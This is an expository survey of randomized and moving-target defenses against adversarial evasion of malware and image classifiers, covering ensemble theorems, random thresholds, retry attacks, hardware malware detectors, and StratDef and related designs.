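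In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made a more general case for random choice by proving that no fixed classifier is the best possible against every attack if attackers incur even a small penalty for altering a sample. Whenever the defender retrains against the current best attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

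They also proved that a mix can always beat a given fixed classifier. The defender finds the best attack on that classifier, adds a second classifier that performs best against that attack, and uses the original with a high enough probability α. In the main version of the theorem, the attacker incurs a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered sample, and α must be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty, so it isn't worth making.

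Boosted Adversarial Training, the defense built on this theorem, uses two neural networks. The first goes through ordinary adversarial training, and the second is trained on images altered to fool the first. For each input, the defense picks the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, it labeled 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew both networks and their probabilities.

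Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack had been too weak. The attack followed the gradient of the networks' average loss, a smooth measure of how wrong they are. But the chance that a randomly chosen network makes an error depends only on which networks give the wrong label, and the change that raises the average loss fastest may not fool any of them.

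In an invented example of this, two models are equally likely to be chosen, and each gives a malicious file a score of 1.0 and flags any file that scores zero or more. The attacker can make two additions to the file.

| Addition | Lowers model 1's score by | Lowers model 2's score by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

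An attacker who chooses by the average picks C and D. Both models then score the file at 0.2 and flag it, so the defense looks perfect. A and B have worse averages, but they lower model 1's score to −0.2, so the file gets through half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear models, the gradient attack effectively attacks a blended classifier that isn't in the ensemble. The attack can therefore miss a change to the input that would succeed. A defender can make this worse by training the models so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

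A thorough attacker would instead take every group of models (31 groups for five models), look for a change that fools the whole group, and keep the change whose group has the highest total probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the models one at a time rather than searching every group. It first finds a change that fools the most likely model, then adjusts it to fool each of the others in turn, keeping an adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Against this attack, Boosted Adversarial Training did worse than a single adversarially trained network on all five network designs they tried.

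### When a random draw helps

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), a later paper by the same two researchers, works out when randomizing helps at all. Its key quantity is a model's adversarial risk η, the share of inputs the model gets wrong when the attacker makes the best permitted change to each. If all the inputs are malicious files, η is the evasion rate against a perfect attacker.

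With two models, every file belongs to one of five groups. The table gives invented shares for each group in two cases. In both cases, model 1 has a risk of 0.5 and model 2 has a risk of 0.4.

| What the attacker can do | Chance of evading an even draw | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not with the same change | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Fool both models with one change | 100% | 10% | 35% |
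| Fool only model 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Fool only model 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Fool neither | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of an even draw | | 30% | 42.5% |

R₁ is the first group, and P(R₁) is its share of the files. An even draw has a risk of

½ × (η₁ + η₂ − P(R₁))

The theorem states that a random draw beats both models if and only if

P(R₁) > |η₁ − η₂|

and that the even split is then the best one. Otherwise, the defender should use the better model alone. In case 1, P(R₁) is 0.3, which exceeds the difference of 0.1, and the risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3. In case 2, P(R₁) is only 0.05, so the defender should use model 2 all the time and accept a risk of 0.4.

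Mixing the models doesn't help on files outside R₁. If one change fools both models, the probability of choosing each one doesn't matter, and if the attacker can fool only one model, the defender should use the other. P(R₁) tends to be small in practice because altered samples that fool one model often fool the other.

A veto vote would miss only the files in the second row, 10% in case 1 and 35% in case 2. It never misses more malware than a random draw from the same models, so the draw's only possible advantages are fewer false positives and less computation.

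The theorem also compares the mix only with its two members, and a third model might be better than the mix. In an example by Meunier and colleagues, the attacker can make each of two classifiers wrong every time, and choosing between them with equal probability reduces the risk to 75%. But half of the inputs belong to each class, so a classifier that gives every input the same label would be wrong only 50% of the time.

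For M models, numbered from the lowest risk to the highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no choice of probabilities can bring the ensemble's risk below the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M

If two models have risks of 0.4 and 0.5, the ensemble's risk can't fall below 0.25. Adding a third model with a risk of 0.6 lowers this limit to 0.2. The ensemble can reach the limit only if its models' weaknesses hardly overlap. Its risk also can't exceed that of its worst member, which isn't guaranteed when the models' scores are averaged.

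These results explain why Boosted Adversarial Training was a poor design. The attacker can fool the method's second network on practically every image, so the two risks are far apart and the condition is hard to meet. An uneven split such as 80:20 also can't be the single best choice for two models. Pinot and colleagues' theorem allows uneven splits because its attackers are penalized for each altered sample, but the gradient attack in their main comparison had no such penalty.

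Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method trains each new network on images altered to fool the current mix, including the new network, so that no member is easy to fool. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with their stronger attack. A single small network labeled 42.0% of attacked images correctly, and choosing at random among five networks trained by their method raised this to 47.4%. Five networks that differed only in their random starting points reached 45.8%, so most of the gain was possible without their method. Choosing at random among four networks did about as well as a conventional ensemble of four (46.4% and 46.3%) with a quarter of the computation per image.

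Choosing at random among five networks reduced the risk from 58% for a single network to 53%. If the five were equally robust and shared no weaknesses, the risk could have fallen to about 12%.

### When evasion has a price

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's theory, permitted changes cost the attacker nothing. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, instead give every change a cost, as Biggio and colleagues did. Geary and Gouk study people who alter their data to get a favorable decision, such as a loan. In their model, raising the probability of acceptance from 0 to 1 is worth 2, so raising it from 0 to 0.5 is worth 1.

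An even draw between two models can then discourage gaming in several ways. Suppose acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, fooling either model alone costs 1.5, and fooling both costs 3. The applicant would fool a single known model. Against the random draw, fooling one model gives only a half chance of acceptance, which is worth 1, so the applicant does nothing. If fooling one model costs only 0.5 and fooling both still costs 3, the applicant fools one but is accepted only half the time. An applicant whom one model already accepts may settle for that half chance if fooling the other would cost more than 1.

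Geary and Gouk prove that an even mix of two models beats the best single model exactly when the total gain from mixing exceeds the two models' combined shortfall against that best model. The gain can be negative in their setting, because deserving applicants also alter their data and mixing hinders them too. In malware detection, usually only attackers alter their data, so the same effects help the defender.

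On three datasets, choosing between two decision trees with equal probability beat the best single tree when gaming the classifier was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees made little difference.

They also compared random choice with keeping a single model secret. Secrecy could work better when each applicant acted alone, but it lost its advantage once applicants pooled a small number of observations. Random choice kept its advantage because it depended only on hiding the next draw.

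Some designers would still prefer consistent verdicts. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to fix a noise-adding classifier's random draws in advance while keeping its performance. Part of the motivation is that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. If the draws stay secret, the classifier becomes a keyed detector, with the same weakness to probing.

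### Random thresholds

A defender can also use a single model and randomize its threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies this for intrusion detection. Its running example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. Guessing faster is worth more to the attacker but is easier to detect. If the threshold is fixed and the attacker knows it, they guess just below the rate that would trigger detection and never get caught.

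Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lenient threshold allows 10 guesses per second and the strict one allows 4. The attacker gains 1 for each guess per second and loses 2 if the detector catches and blocks them. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability s, guessing at full speed earns on average

10(1 − s) − 2s = 10 − 12s

Guessing at the slow speed always earns the attacker 4. Once s exceeds 0.5, the attacker does better to slow down. The defender then always faces the slower attack, but has the strict threshold's extra false alarms only about half the time.

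Lisý and colleagues calculated the best odds for choosing each detection threshold at random, using 34 sets of error rates measured on a real intrusion detector and assumed values for the attacker's rewards and penalties. Compared with the best fixed threshold, randomizing reduced the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% (15% on average) if the attacker knew the odds before choosing, and by 0.5% to 14% (9% on average) if both sides chose at the same time.

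For attacks on SSH, a remote login service, the defender used the threshold best suited to everyday conditions 54% of the time. It used stricter thresholds often enough to make the attacker cut the attack's intensity by more than half. Two thresholds were enough for a substantial saving. These results are calculations that assume the attacker maximizes profit, and they were not tested on real attackers.

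As in the example by Biggio and colleagues, an attack that passes the strict threshold also passes the lenient one. Choosing the threshold at random therefore helps only if attackers lose something by weakening their attacks enough to pass the strict one, but it doesn't require models that fail on different samples.

### Drawing the weights themselves

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both sides choose at random from a continuous range of options. The defender draws the weights of a linear model from one probability distribution, and the attacker draws altered samples from another. The defender tries to minimize classification errors without letting the weights grow too large, while the attacker tries to get malicious samples through without changing them too much. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, which exists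 if each side's expected cost varies continuously and has no separate valleys as that side adjusts its own distribution.

The researchers tested the method on emails from the public collection used in the SpamAssassin experiment, with 1,000 words as features, and on about 12,000 PDF files, with 114 keywords as features. The attacker knew the classifier perfectly, and could add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. All the classifiers ran at a false positive rate of 1%.

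On spam, the new method kept a higher detection rate under attack than an ordinary linear SVM or an earlier game-theoretic method without random choice. On PDFs, it was also significantly more robust than both, but its detection rate was slightly lower when there was no attack. The simulated attackers didn't follow the game's equilibrium strategy, so the benefit doesn't depend on their doing so.

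However, a third method, which trains a linear model to withstand the worst possible changes to a limited number of features, did well on both tasks without any randomness. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the success of both methods on spam to more uniform weights, like those of the hardened Drebin. They also found that training against a simulated attacker tends to draw the boundary more tightly around the benign samples. They leave open how much the probability distributions contribute.

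### Where the assumptions fail

The theories that assign a cost to evasion require the defender to know that cost. Lisý and colleagues assume that all rational attackers have the same rewards and penalties, and Geary and Gouk assume one cost function that the defender knows. A small error in these values can undo the benefit of randomizing. Suppose the defender in the password example uses the strict threshold 55% of the time. An attacker who loses 2 when blocked earns 3.4 on average at full speed, so they prefer the slow attack, which earns 4. An attacker who loses nothing when blocked, because they can switch to a new address for free, earns 4.5 on average at full speed and doesn't slow down.

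The coin toss between the lenient and strict models is just as sensitive to the value of a successful evasion. If that value is 7 instead of 5, the small change earns 0.5 on average and the large change earns 1, so the attacker makes the large change and gets past both models every time. Random choice may therefore deter spammers with thin margins but not a ransomware gang. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) proposes inferring attackers' preferences from data before setting the odds, but past attacks may be a poor guide to an attacker with different aims.

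Changes to programs are also discrete, unlike those in most image attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition still holds, because it covers any limited set of permitted changes, but P(R₁) is hard to measure. To put a file in R₁, the defender must show that no permitted edit fools both models, and a search without gradients can easily miss one. Every miss inflates the estimate of P(R₁), so a weak attack makes randomization look useful, as it did for Boosted Adversarial Training.

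Most of these models also assume a single round between attacker and defender. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that their single-stage model doesn't capture how real malware often evolves slowly in response to filters. The risk in the theorems is per decision, so a file with a 30% chance of getting through has that chance again each time the attacker sends it.

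## Repeated attempts against a random detector

An attacker who emails a malicious attachment to a company needs only one copy to get through, but malware on a continuously monitored machine has to pass every check while it runs. Randomizing the detector anew for each decision helps the attacker in the first case and can help the defender in the second.

### When one success is enough

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps sending the same input. If a random detector catches a file with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it catches all N tries with probability

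pᴺ

If the detector has a probability p = 0.9 of catching the file on each independent try, it catches all ten tries only 35% of the time. The other 65% of the time, the attacker gets through at least once, without altering the file or learning anything about the detector. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

A fixed detector that catches 90% of files misses the same 10% however often the attacker resends them. Lucas and colleagues show that once the attacker can retry, a random detector is at best as good as a fixed one with the same average accuracy. This result is an average over many files, and the random detector can still be better on a particular file. If the fixed detector always misses a file that the random one catches 90% of the time, the random one is better on that file after any number of tries.

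How much retrying helps an attacker depends on whether the models fail on different files. The table compares two hypothetical pools of ten models, with every model equally likely to make the decision. It shows the share of malicious files that get through at least once.

| Tries per file | Every file fools one model in ten | One file in ten fools all the models, the rest fool none |
|---|---|---|
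| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

Disagreement between models can lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a persistent attacker can exploit it. A file that fools any model in the pool will get through if the attacker submits it enough times. The random detector then does no better than one that flags a file only when every model does.

Anyone reporting an evasion rate for a random detector also has to state whether it counts files or attempts. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) counts attempts, because a detector may label the same sample correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. In the first pool above, the rate is 10% per attempt but 65% per file after ten tries.

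### Fixed noise against fresh noise

Lucas and colleagues tested their argument on image classifiers, not malware detectors. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common label. The researchers compared it with a version that reuses the same noise for every decision. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The simulated attacker resubmitted each image unaltered until the classifier made a mistake.

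The fixed version's accuracy stayed level as the number of attempts grew, while the random version's accuracy fell. The random version did worse at every vote size, including the 100 copies per vote that its designers used.

The researchers also tested whether fresh noise helps against an attacker who knows the whole system and alters the images. They attacked three randomized defenses, each with fresh noise and with fixed noise. Fixing the noise made almost no difference for two of them, including smoothing with at least five copies per vote. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. It labeled 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and cycling through three matched the result with fresh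 noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from noise removal and advise designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. But 21 percentage points is a large loss, and a detector that cycles through three patterns can still give the same input different verdicts. The result could also mean that the changing noise disrupts this particular attack, and that a better attack would work equally well against both versions.

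Lucas and colleagues also object to randomness because it makes a detector harder to evaluate. Fresh noise makes it hard to tell whether the gradient is a useful guide for an attack, and it interferes with the query attacks that researchers use as a cross-check. An evaluator therefore has to design a special attack for each kind of randomness. With a fixed detector, the evaluator can test a grid of points in a small slice of the possible inputs to see whether the gradient attack missed any errors. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a fixed version of it.

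### Limits on trying again

The retry calculation assumes that querying the detector is "cheap and not risky". At p = 0.9, the attacker triggers nine alarms on average before the first success. An operator who logs them can block the sender, or keep the first malicious verdict and apply it to every later copy of the file. If a successful attempt is worth V to the attacker and each detection costs them L, another try pays only if

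(1 − p)V > pL

which at p = 0.9 means that V must be more than nine times L. Detection costs a spammer with disposable accounts almost nothing, but an intruder could lose access to a network that took months to get into.

The defender can also tie the random draw to the input, so that identical inputs always get the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against copying a classifier through its outputs, does this and accepts that the inputs it gets wrong stay wrong. This would work poorly for malware detection if the draw depends on the exact contents of the file. An attacker can often add a meaningless byte to the end of a program without affecting how it runs, and each new byte would produce a new draw. The same method works against an operator who stores verdicts only for exact copies.

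Attackers can also retry against a fixed detector by sending new variants. If ten variants each have an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 65% of the time, the same as when an attacker sends one file ten times to a random detector that passes it 10% of the time. Making variants takes more work than resending a file, but a fixed detector gives the attacker reliable feedback about which edits help.

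Random verdicts make a detector's feedback less reliable, but an attacker can compensate by repeating each query. Sethi and colleagues submitted each probe five times. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a defense against query attacks, avoids fresh randomness partly because an attacker who knew about the randomness could resend an input until two different outputs appeared, which would take only a few queries.

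### A random set of antivirus engines

*Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (Crawford, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposes drawing a few antivirus engines at random from a large collection for each scan. The chosen engines decide by a veto vote. The attacker can't predict which engines will scan the file, and the defender doesn't have to run the whole collection.

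The researchers altered malware until it evaded one of two published detectors, then submitted 200 of the altered files to VirusTotal, where 67 engines scanned them. From the results, they calculated how often a random set of engines would include at least one that flagged the file. The average was 95% for sets of five and 99.5% for sets of ten. They didn't build a system that picks engines at random, and neither of the two detectors was among the 67 engines. They acknowledge that an attack designed to transfer between engines could change the results significantly.

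The 99.5% detection rate is for a single scan. If every file had the same 0.5% chance of passing, and each scan used a new set of ten engines, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 140 scans. But the chance of passing varies widely between files, depending on how many of the 67 engines flag them.

| Engines that flag the file | Chance of passing one scan by ten random engines | Scans needed for at least an even chance of passing |
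|---|---|---|
| 35 of 67 | 0.03% | about 2,700 |
| 20 of 67 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 5 of 67 | 43% | 2 |

An attacker could use a checking service like AVCheck to find the file that the fewest engines flag, and would send that one. The average over 200 files not selected this way is weak evidence of how well that attacker would do.

Repetition can also help the defender, who can rescan stored files every night with a new set of engines. The malware in the last row would then probably be detected within a week. But a benign program that only one of the 67 engines wrongly flags would have a 15% chance of causing a false alarm each night, and a 90% chance of causing at least one within two weeks.

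### Malware that must pass every check

Hardware malware detectors classify a program's behavior in short windows, often of about 10,000 instructions, and repeat this for as long as the program runs. They monitor what the program does on the processor, such as which kinds of instructions it runs and how it uses memory. Many read performance counters, which are circuits built into the processor to count such events.

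If each check catches a malicious program with probability c, and the checks are independent, at least one of K checks catches it with probability

1 − (1 − c)ᴷ

When c is only 0.1, twenty checks catch the malware 88% of the time. A weak detector can therefore be useful if it checks the malware enough times.

The calculation assumes that each window gives the detector an independent chance to catch the program. If the 10% instead means that the detector flags the same tenth of malicious programs in every window, twenty checks still catch only 10%. The calculation also assumes that one alarm is enough to flag a program, which can make false alarms too common. If each window of a benign program had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of benign programs would trigger at least one in twenty windows.

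### Switching between hardware detectors

Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues showed in *RHMD* (2017) how easily an attacker can evade a fixed hardware detector. The attacker runs programs on a machine with a similar detector, records the verdicts and uses them to train a copy. The attacker then inserts harmless instructions that the copy associates with benign programs. Copies of one simple linear detector were wrong less than 1% of the time. Adding one instruction to each block of code hid most malware from that detector and slowed the malware by about 10%.

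The researchers retrained a neural-network detector on the evasive malware, attacked it again and repeated the cycle. After seven generations, the network could no longer separate malware from benign programs.

The resilient detector, RHMD, switches at random between several models. The models use three kinds of features (instruction types, memory access patterns and processor events such as taken branches) and two window lengths, which gives up to six combinations. With all six in the pool, the attacker's copy of the detector was wrong about 25% of the time. Malware built with this copy no longer evaded detection reliably, and larger and more varied pools resisted attack better. Without an attack, RHMD is as accurate as the average of its models, so it is somewhat less accurate than the best one. Adding three detectors to an open-source processor core increased its area by 1.72% and its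 power use by 0.78%.

The 25% error offers less protection than it seems to. No single copy of the detector can match its random verdicts, but an attacker whose malware fools every model doesn't need to predict which one comes next. Khasawneh and colleagues confirm that an attacker who knows the models can evade RHMD by defeating each in turn, although the extra instructions slow the malware further. They exclude this attacker from their threat model.

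They also point out that evasion must succeed in window after window. RHMD does choose its model at random each time, but the calculation above doesn't directly apply to it, because one alarm isn't enough for detection. RHMD averages its decisions over several windows to make up for the low accuracy of single windows.

Suppose a malicious program fools two of three equally likely models, and the third flags it whenever it is chosen. Over 20 windows, the chance of never choosing the third model is 0.03%, so a detector that acts on a single alarm would almost certainly catch the program. If the detector requires alarms in at least half of the windows, the program passes 91% of the time. Over many windows, the random choices even out, and the detector behaves much like a fixed ensemble that averages its members' verdicts.

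In a follow-up study, *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion*, Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) use game theory to choose the switching probabilities. According to *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026), this caught more than 45% of the ordinary malware and 30% of the evasive malware that the original RHMD had missed.

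### Noise from a lower voltage

Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, make the arithmetic of a single neural network unreliable. They lower the processor's supply voltage without slowing its clock, so some multiplications don't finish in time and produce wrong bits. For a later version of the paper, they measured these faults on an Intel processor and found that the wrong bits changed from run to run, even with the same inputs. For the security tests, however, they simulated the faults in software.

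The detector lost about 2% of its accuracy at a 10% fault rate. The attacker copied the detector by training another neural network on its verdicts, then added instructions to malware until the copy classified the malware as benign.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy agrees with the detector, attacker has its training data | 99% | 86% |
| Copy agrees with the detector, attacker has other data | 99% | 75.5% |
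| Altered malware evades the detector, attacker has its training data | 84% | 5.9% |
| Altered malware evades the detector, attacker has other data | 81.2% | 4.2% |

The detector also caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that got past the strongest version of RHMD.

The drop from 84% to 5.9% is surprisingly large. If the noise pushed scores up and down equally, malware just past the boundary should still evade detection about half the time in any one window. The malware may have had to pass several windows, or the noise may favor malicious verdicts. In either case, an attacker who knew about the noise could add more instructions to move the malware further from the boundary. Because all the noisy verdicts come from the same underlying model, the attacker could also average repeated queries to copy it more accurately. The researchers tested neither approach. Adding more noise would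 not necessarily help, because evasion became more successful as the fault rate rose in the 2021 experiments.

The same experiments give direct evidence on whether detections in different windows are independent. Without noise, the detector caught 85.7% of malware within 500 windows. If the windows were independent, each would catch malware only about 0.4% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that classifies 92.6% of malicious programs correctly. More likely, some programs look benign in nearly every window. If fresh noise gave the detector a new chance at these programs in each window, it should have caught more of them, but at a 10% fault rate it caught slightly less malware, 84.4%. Nobody had altered this malware to evade detection, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would catch evasive malware.

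The noisy detector reduces power use by around 15%. It took 7 microseconds per decision, compared with 7.7 for an RHMD with two models. In a hardware implementation, that RHMD needed about three times as much logic as a single unprotected detector. RHMD's 1.72% increase in area is relative to a whole processor core, so the two figures are consistent.

But the right voltage differs between chips and changes with temperature, so every device needs its own calibration. The defender must also keep control of the voltage, since an attacker who can change it can turn the defense off. Lasting faults are a separate danger. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in many hardware detectors and found that a single flipped bit cut malware detection to zero in one linear detector.

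### Rotating the performance counters

A processor may have hundreds of performance counters, but it can read only a few at once. An attacker who knows which counters the detector reads can add instructions that change those counts. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) trains several classifiers on different sets of counters and picks one classifier at random for each interval.

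When the researchers altered the counter readings to mislead the detector, rotation restored its accuracy almost to the original level. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, which differs from the evasion rate. Adding more classifiers reduced accuracy, and every classifier in the pool takes up area on the chip.

The paper calculates that an attacker's chance of guessing the right combination of counters and classifiers is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴. Like the number of possible keys for a keyed detector, this figure is weak evidence of security, because malware that looks benign to every classifier in the pool evades detection regardless of the order in which they run. The tests didn't cover such malware, since nobody had adapted the altered traces to the rotation.

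The intervals are unlikely to be independent either. Different counters record different effects of the same activity, and a program that runs many harmless instructions can change several counts at once. Counter readings also vary between runs of the same program, which is why Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh avoided them in their experiments. That variation could give the detector a few more chances to catch malware, but it also gives the detector more chances to flag benign programs.

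## Detectors that change over time

A file that fools one model in a fixed pool will keep fooling that model as long as the pool is in use, however the detector chooses among its models. A moving-target defense is meant to shorten that time, so that the detector starts catching files it used to miss.

Designers have to decide how to build the pool of models, what triggers a change, and which model answers each query. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) calls these decisions "what to move", "when to move" and "how to move".

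Changing the pool helps little if the new models share the old ones' weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has 100 altered files that evade the current pool. If 90 of them also evade the next pool, the attacker has lost only ten. If the same 90 evade every later pool too, changing the pool more often won't stop them.

When the new models do differ from the old ones, it matters what triggers the change. Suppose the attacker needs 100 queries to get a file past the detector, and the pool changes every 1,000 queries. An attacker who sends all the queries can finish about ten files before each change. On a busy service where the attacker sends only 5% of the queries, the pool changes after 50 of their queries, before they have finished one file.

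### Pools made from one network

DeepMTD was designed for cars that read road signs with a camera. *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews, 2026) describes how it works. Every car ships with the same trained neural network. The car copies the network, adds random noise to the copy's parameters and retrains it. It repeats this until it has, say, 20 networks, which all classify each sign. If they disagree too much, the system treats the image as altered and either asks a human or uses the most common label.

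According to *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey of moving-target defenses, the system generates these networks after deployment. An attacker who buys a car and takes it apart therefore gets the base network and that car's copies, but not other cars' copies. The car can build a new set when it has spare computing time, such as while charging. Building 20 networks takes about 45 minutes, so the car can't respond to an attack by immediately changing its models.

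Morphence, an image classifier, also starts from one network and makes copies with perturbed parameters. It retrains each copy on a differently transformed version of the training images, such as rotated ones, because copies retrained on the same data would tend to become alike again. Some copies then go through adversarial training, while the others keep their accuracy on ordinary images. After a set number of queries, Morphence replaces the whole pool with a new one it has built in the background.

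Every model in the pool classifies each input, and Morphence returns the verdict of the most confident one. Its designers expected the hardened models to be most confident about altered images and the others about ordinary images. But this rule can let a single fooled model decide. If three models call a file malicious with 80%, 85% and 90% confidence, and a fourth calls it benign with 97% confidence, the file passes, although a majority vote or a veto vote would have flagged it.

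Ryan and colleagues point out that Morphence's results sometimes conflict with its designers' expectation. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, adding hardened models to the pool lowered accuracy on ordinary images, as expected, but it also lowered accuracy on images altered by one strong attack.

A bigger problem is that all the models come from the same base model. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), a later version of the system, acknowledges that samples altered to fool one model therefore usually fool the others. Training each copy on different transformations reduced this transfer, but it remained high for attacks that transfer easily, such as a simple one-step gradient attack. A malware version would also need a substitute for image rotation, since rotating a list of permissions and function calls makes no sense.

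### Odds from a game

*MTDeep* (2017) keeps a fixed set of networks and picks one at random for each image. Equal odds would use a weak network as often as a strong one, so *MTDeep* calculates the odds by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game. It is a Stackelberg game because the defender commits to the odds first, and the attacker, who can work them out by watching the system, then picks the best attack against them. The game is Bayesian because the defender knows how likely each kind of user is but not which kind sent a given image.

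The calculation uses measured accuracies. In one of the paper's image tests, a convolutional network correctly labeled 11.63% of images that a gradient attack had altered to fool it. It correctly labeled 47.54% of images altered to fool a second network and 74.65% of those altered to fool a third. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images labeled incorrectly.

Let α be the share of queries that come from attackers, pᵢ the probability of drawing model i, aᵢ its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and rᵢⱼ its accuracy on inputs from attack j. The defender chooses the probabilities that maximize

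(1 − α) × Σ pᵢaᵢ + α × minⱼ Σ pᵢrᵢⱼ

The minimum is there because the attacker picks whichever attack works best against the announced odds.

The result can be a mix of models or a single model. The invented numbers below show the share of altered malware that three models detect when every query is an attack.

| Model | Detects after attack 1 | Detects after attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
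| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 85% | 82% |

With only A and B, the defender should draw each half the time, which detects 50% of the malware whichever attack comes. If the defender adds C, the best strategy is to use C every time, because every draw of A or B would let more malware through. Game theorists call this a pure strategy, and under it the detector no longer varies. But the calculation covers only the attacks that the defender has measured, and it leaves out any benefit from making the detector harder to study.

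### StratDef

Rashid and Such designed StratDef specifically for malware detection. They wanted a more systematic way to choose the pool of models, since earlier designs mostly used a few neural networks that differed only in their training. Their candidates were decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, in ordinary and hardened versions, including the hardened linear model that Demontis and colleagues had built for Drebin.

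StratDef tests every candidate on mixtures of ordinary and altered files, with the share of altered files rising from 0% to 100%. Its score for a candidate is

accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate

F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and AUC measures how well the model's scores separate malware from benign files across all thresholds. The "Best" version of StratDef uses the five highest-scoring candidates at each level of attack. The "Variety" version uses the best candidate from each model family, in the hope that different types will fail on different samples.

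The researchers compared three ways to set the odds. The first solves the same kind of game as MTDeep but also accounts for how many working samples each attack produces, since many attacks on malware rarely produce one. The second ranks the models by score and makes the odds proportional to rank, so five models get 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%. The third uses equal odds as a baseline.

StratDef calculates separate odds for each level of threat. An operator who learned that attacks had increased could switch to a different set of odds, which makes StratDef a moving target in the sense used here. Without such information, StratDef assumes the worst case and keeps the same odds, so it is only a randomized classifier.

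In their own tests of StratDef, Rashid and Such used DREBIN, the Android dataset built for the detector of the same name, and SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. In the hardest test, every file was malware altered by the strongest simulated attacker. The best version of StratDef detected 52.6% of these files on DREBIN and 100% on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, an ordinary neural network detected 7%, an ordinary support vector machine 2%, and a majority vote of StratDef's own models at most 30%. But single models with enough adversarial training came close to StratDef, detecting more than 50% on DREBIN and more than 90% on SLEIPNIR.

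The Variety pools did slightly better than the Best pools. Game-based odds did slightly better than ranked ones, and equal odds did worst. The game-based odds also tended to concentrate on very few models, with at most 30% of the pool in use against the strongest attacker. In one published set of odds for the Best pool on DREBIN, StratDef drew one hardened decision tree 98.55% of the time and a second decision tree the other 1.45%.

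These tests favored the defender because Rashid and Such had used altered samples from the same kinds of attack to harden the candidates, select the pool and set the odds. They also tried an attack they had not prepared StratDef for, in which the attacker trained a single neural network on StratDef's verdicts and altered samples to evade that network. These samples evaded StratDef at most 19% of the time on DREBIN and less than 1% on SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such did not test query attacks, and acknowledged that StratDef can't detect one in progress.

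### Testing four designs on malware

Rashid and Such then tested StratDef alongside three of its predecessors in a study released in 2023 and later revised. They followed each defense's original paper as closely as possible when configuring it.

| Defense | Pool | What triggers a change | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 perturbed copies of one neural network | Idle time | All vote, and the system reports an altered file unless more than 60% agree |
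| Morphence | 4 copies of one neural network, 3 of them hardened | 1,000 queries | The most confident |
| MTDeep | 5 neural networks | Nothing | One, drawn at the game's odds |
| StratDef | The Variety pool | Nothing in this test, which assumed the highest threat throughout | One, drawn at the game's odds |

They compared these with a majority vote and a veto vote of StratDef's models, and with a single adversarially trained neural network.

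The experiments used DREBIN, SLEIPNIR and a set of Android apps from AndroZoo dated 2017 and 2018. The attacks used 229 malicious samples from DREBIN, 230 from SLEIPNIR and 234 from AndroZoo. On DREBIN and AndroZoo, the attacker could add most kinds of feature and remove some, such as network addresses and certain function calls. On SLEIPNIR, the attacker could only add features.

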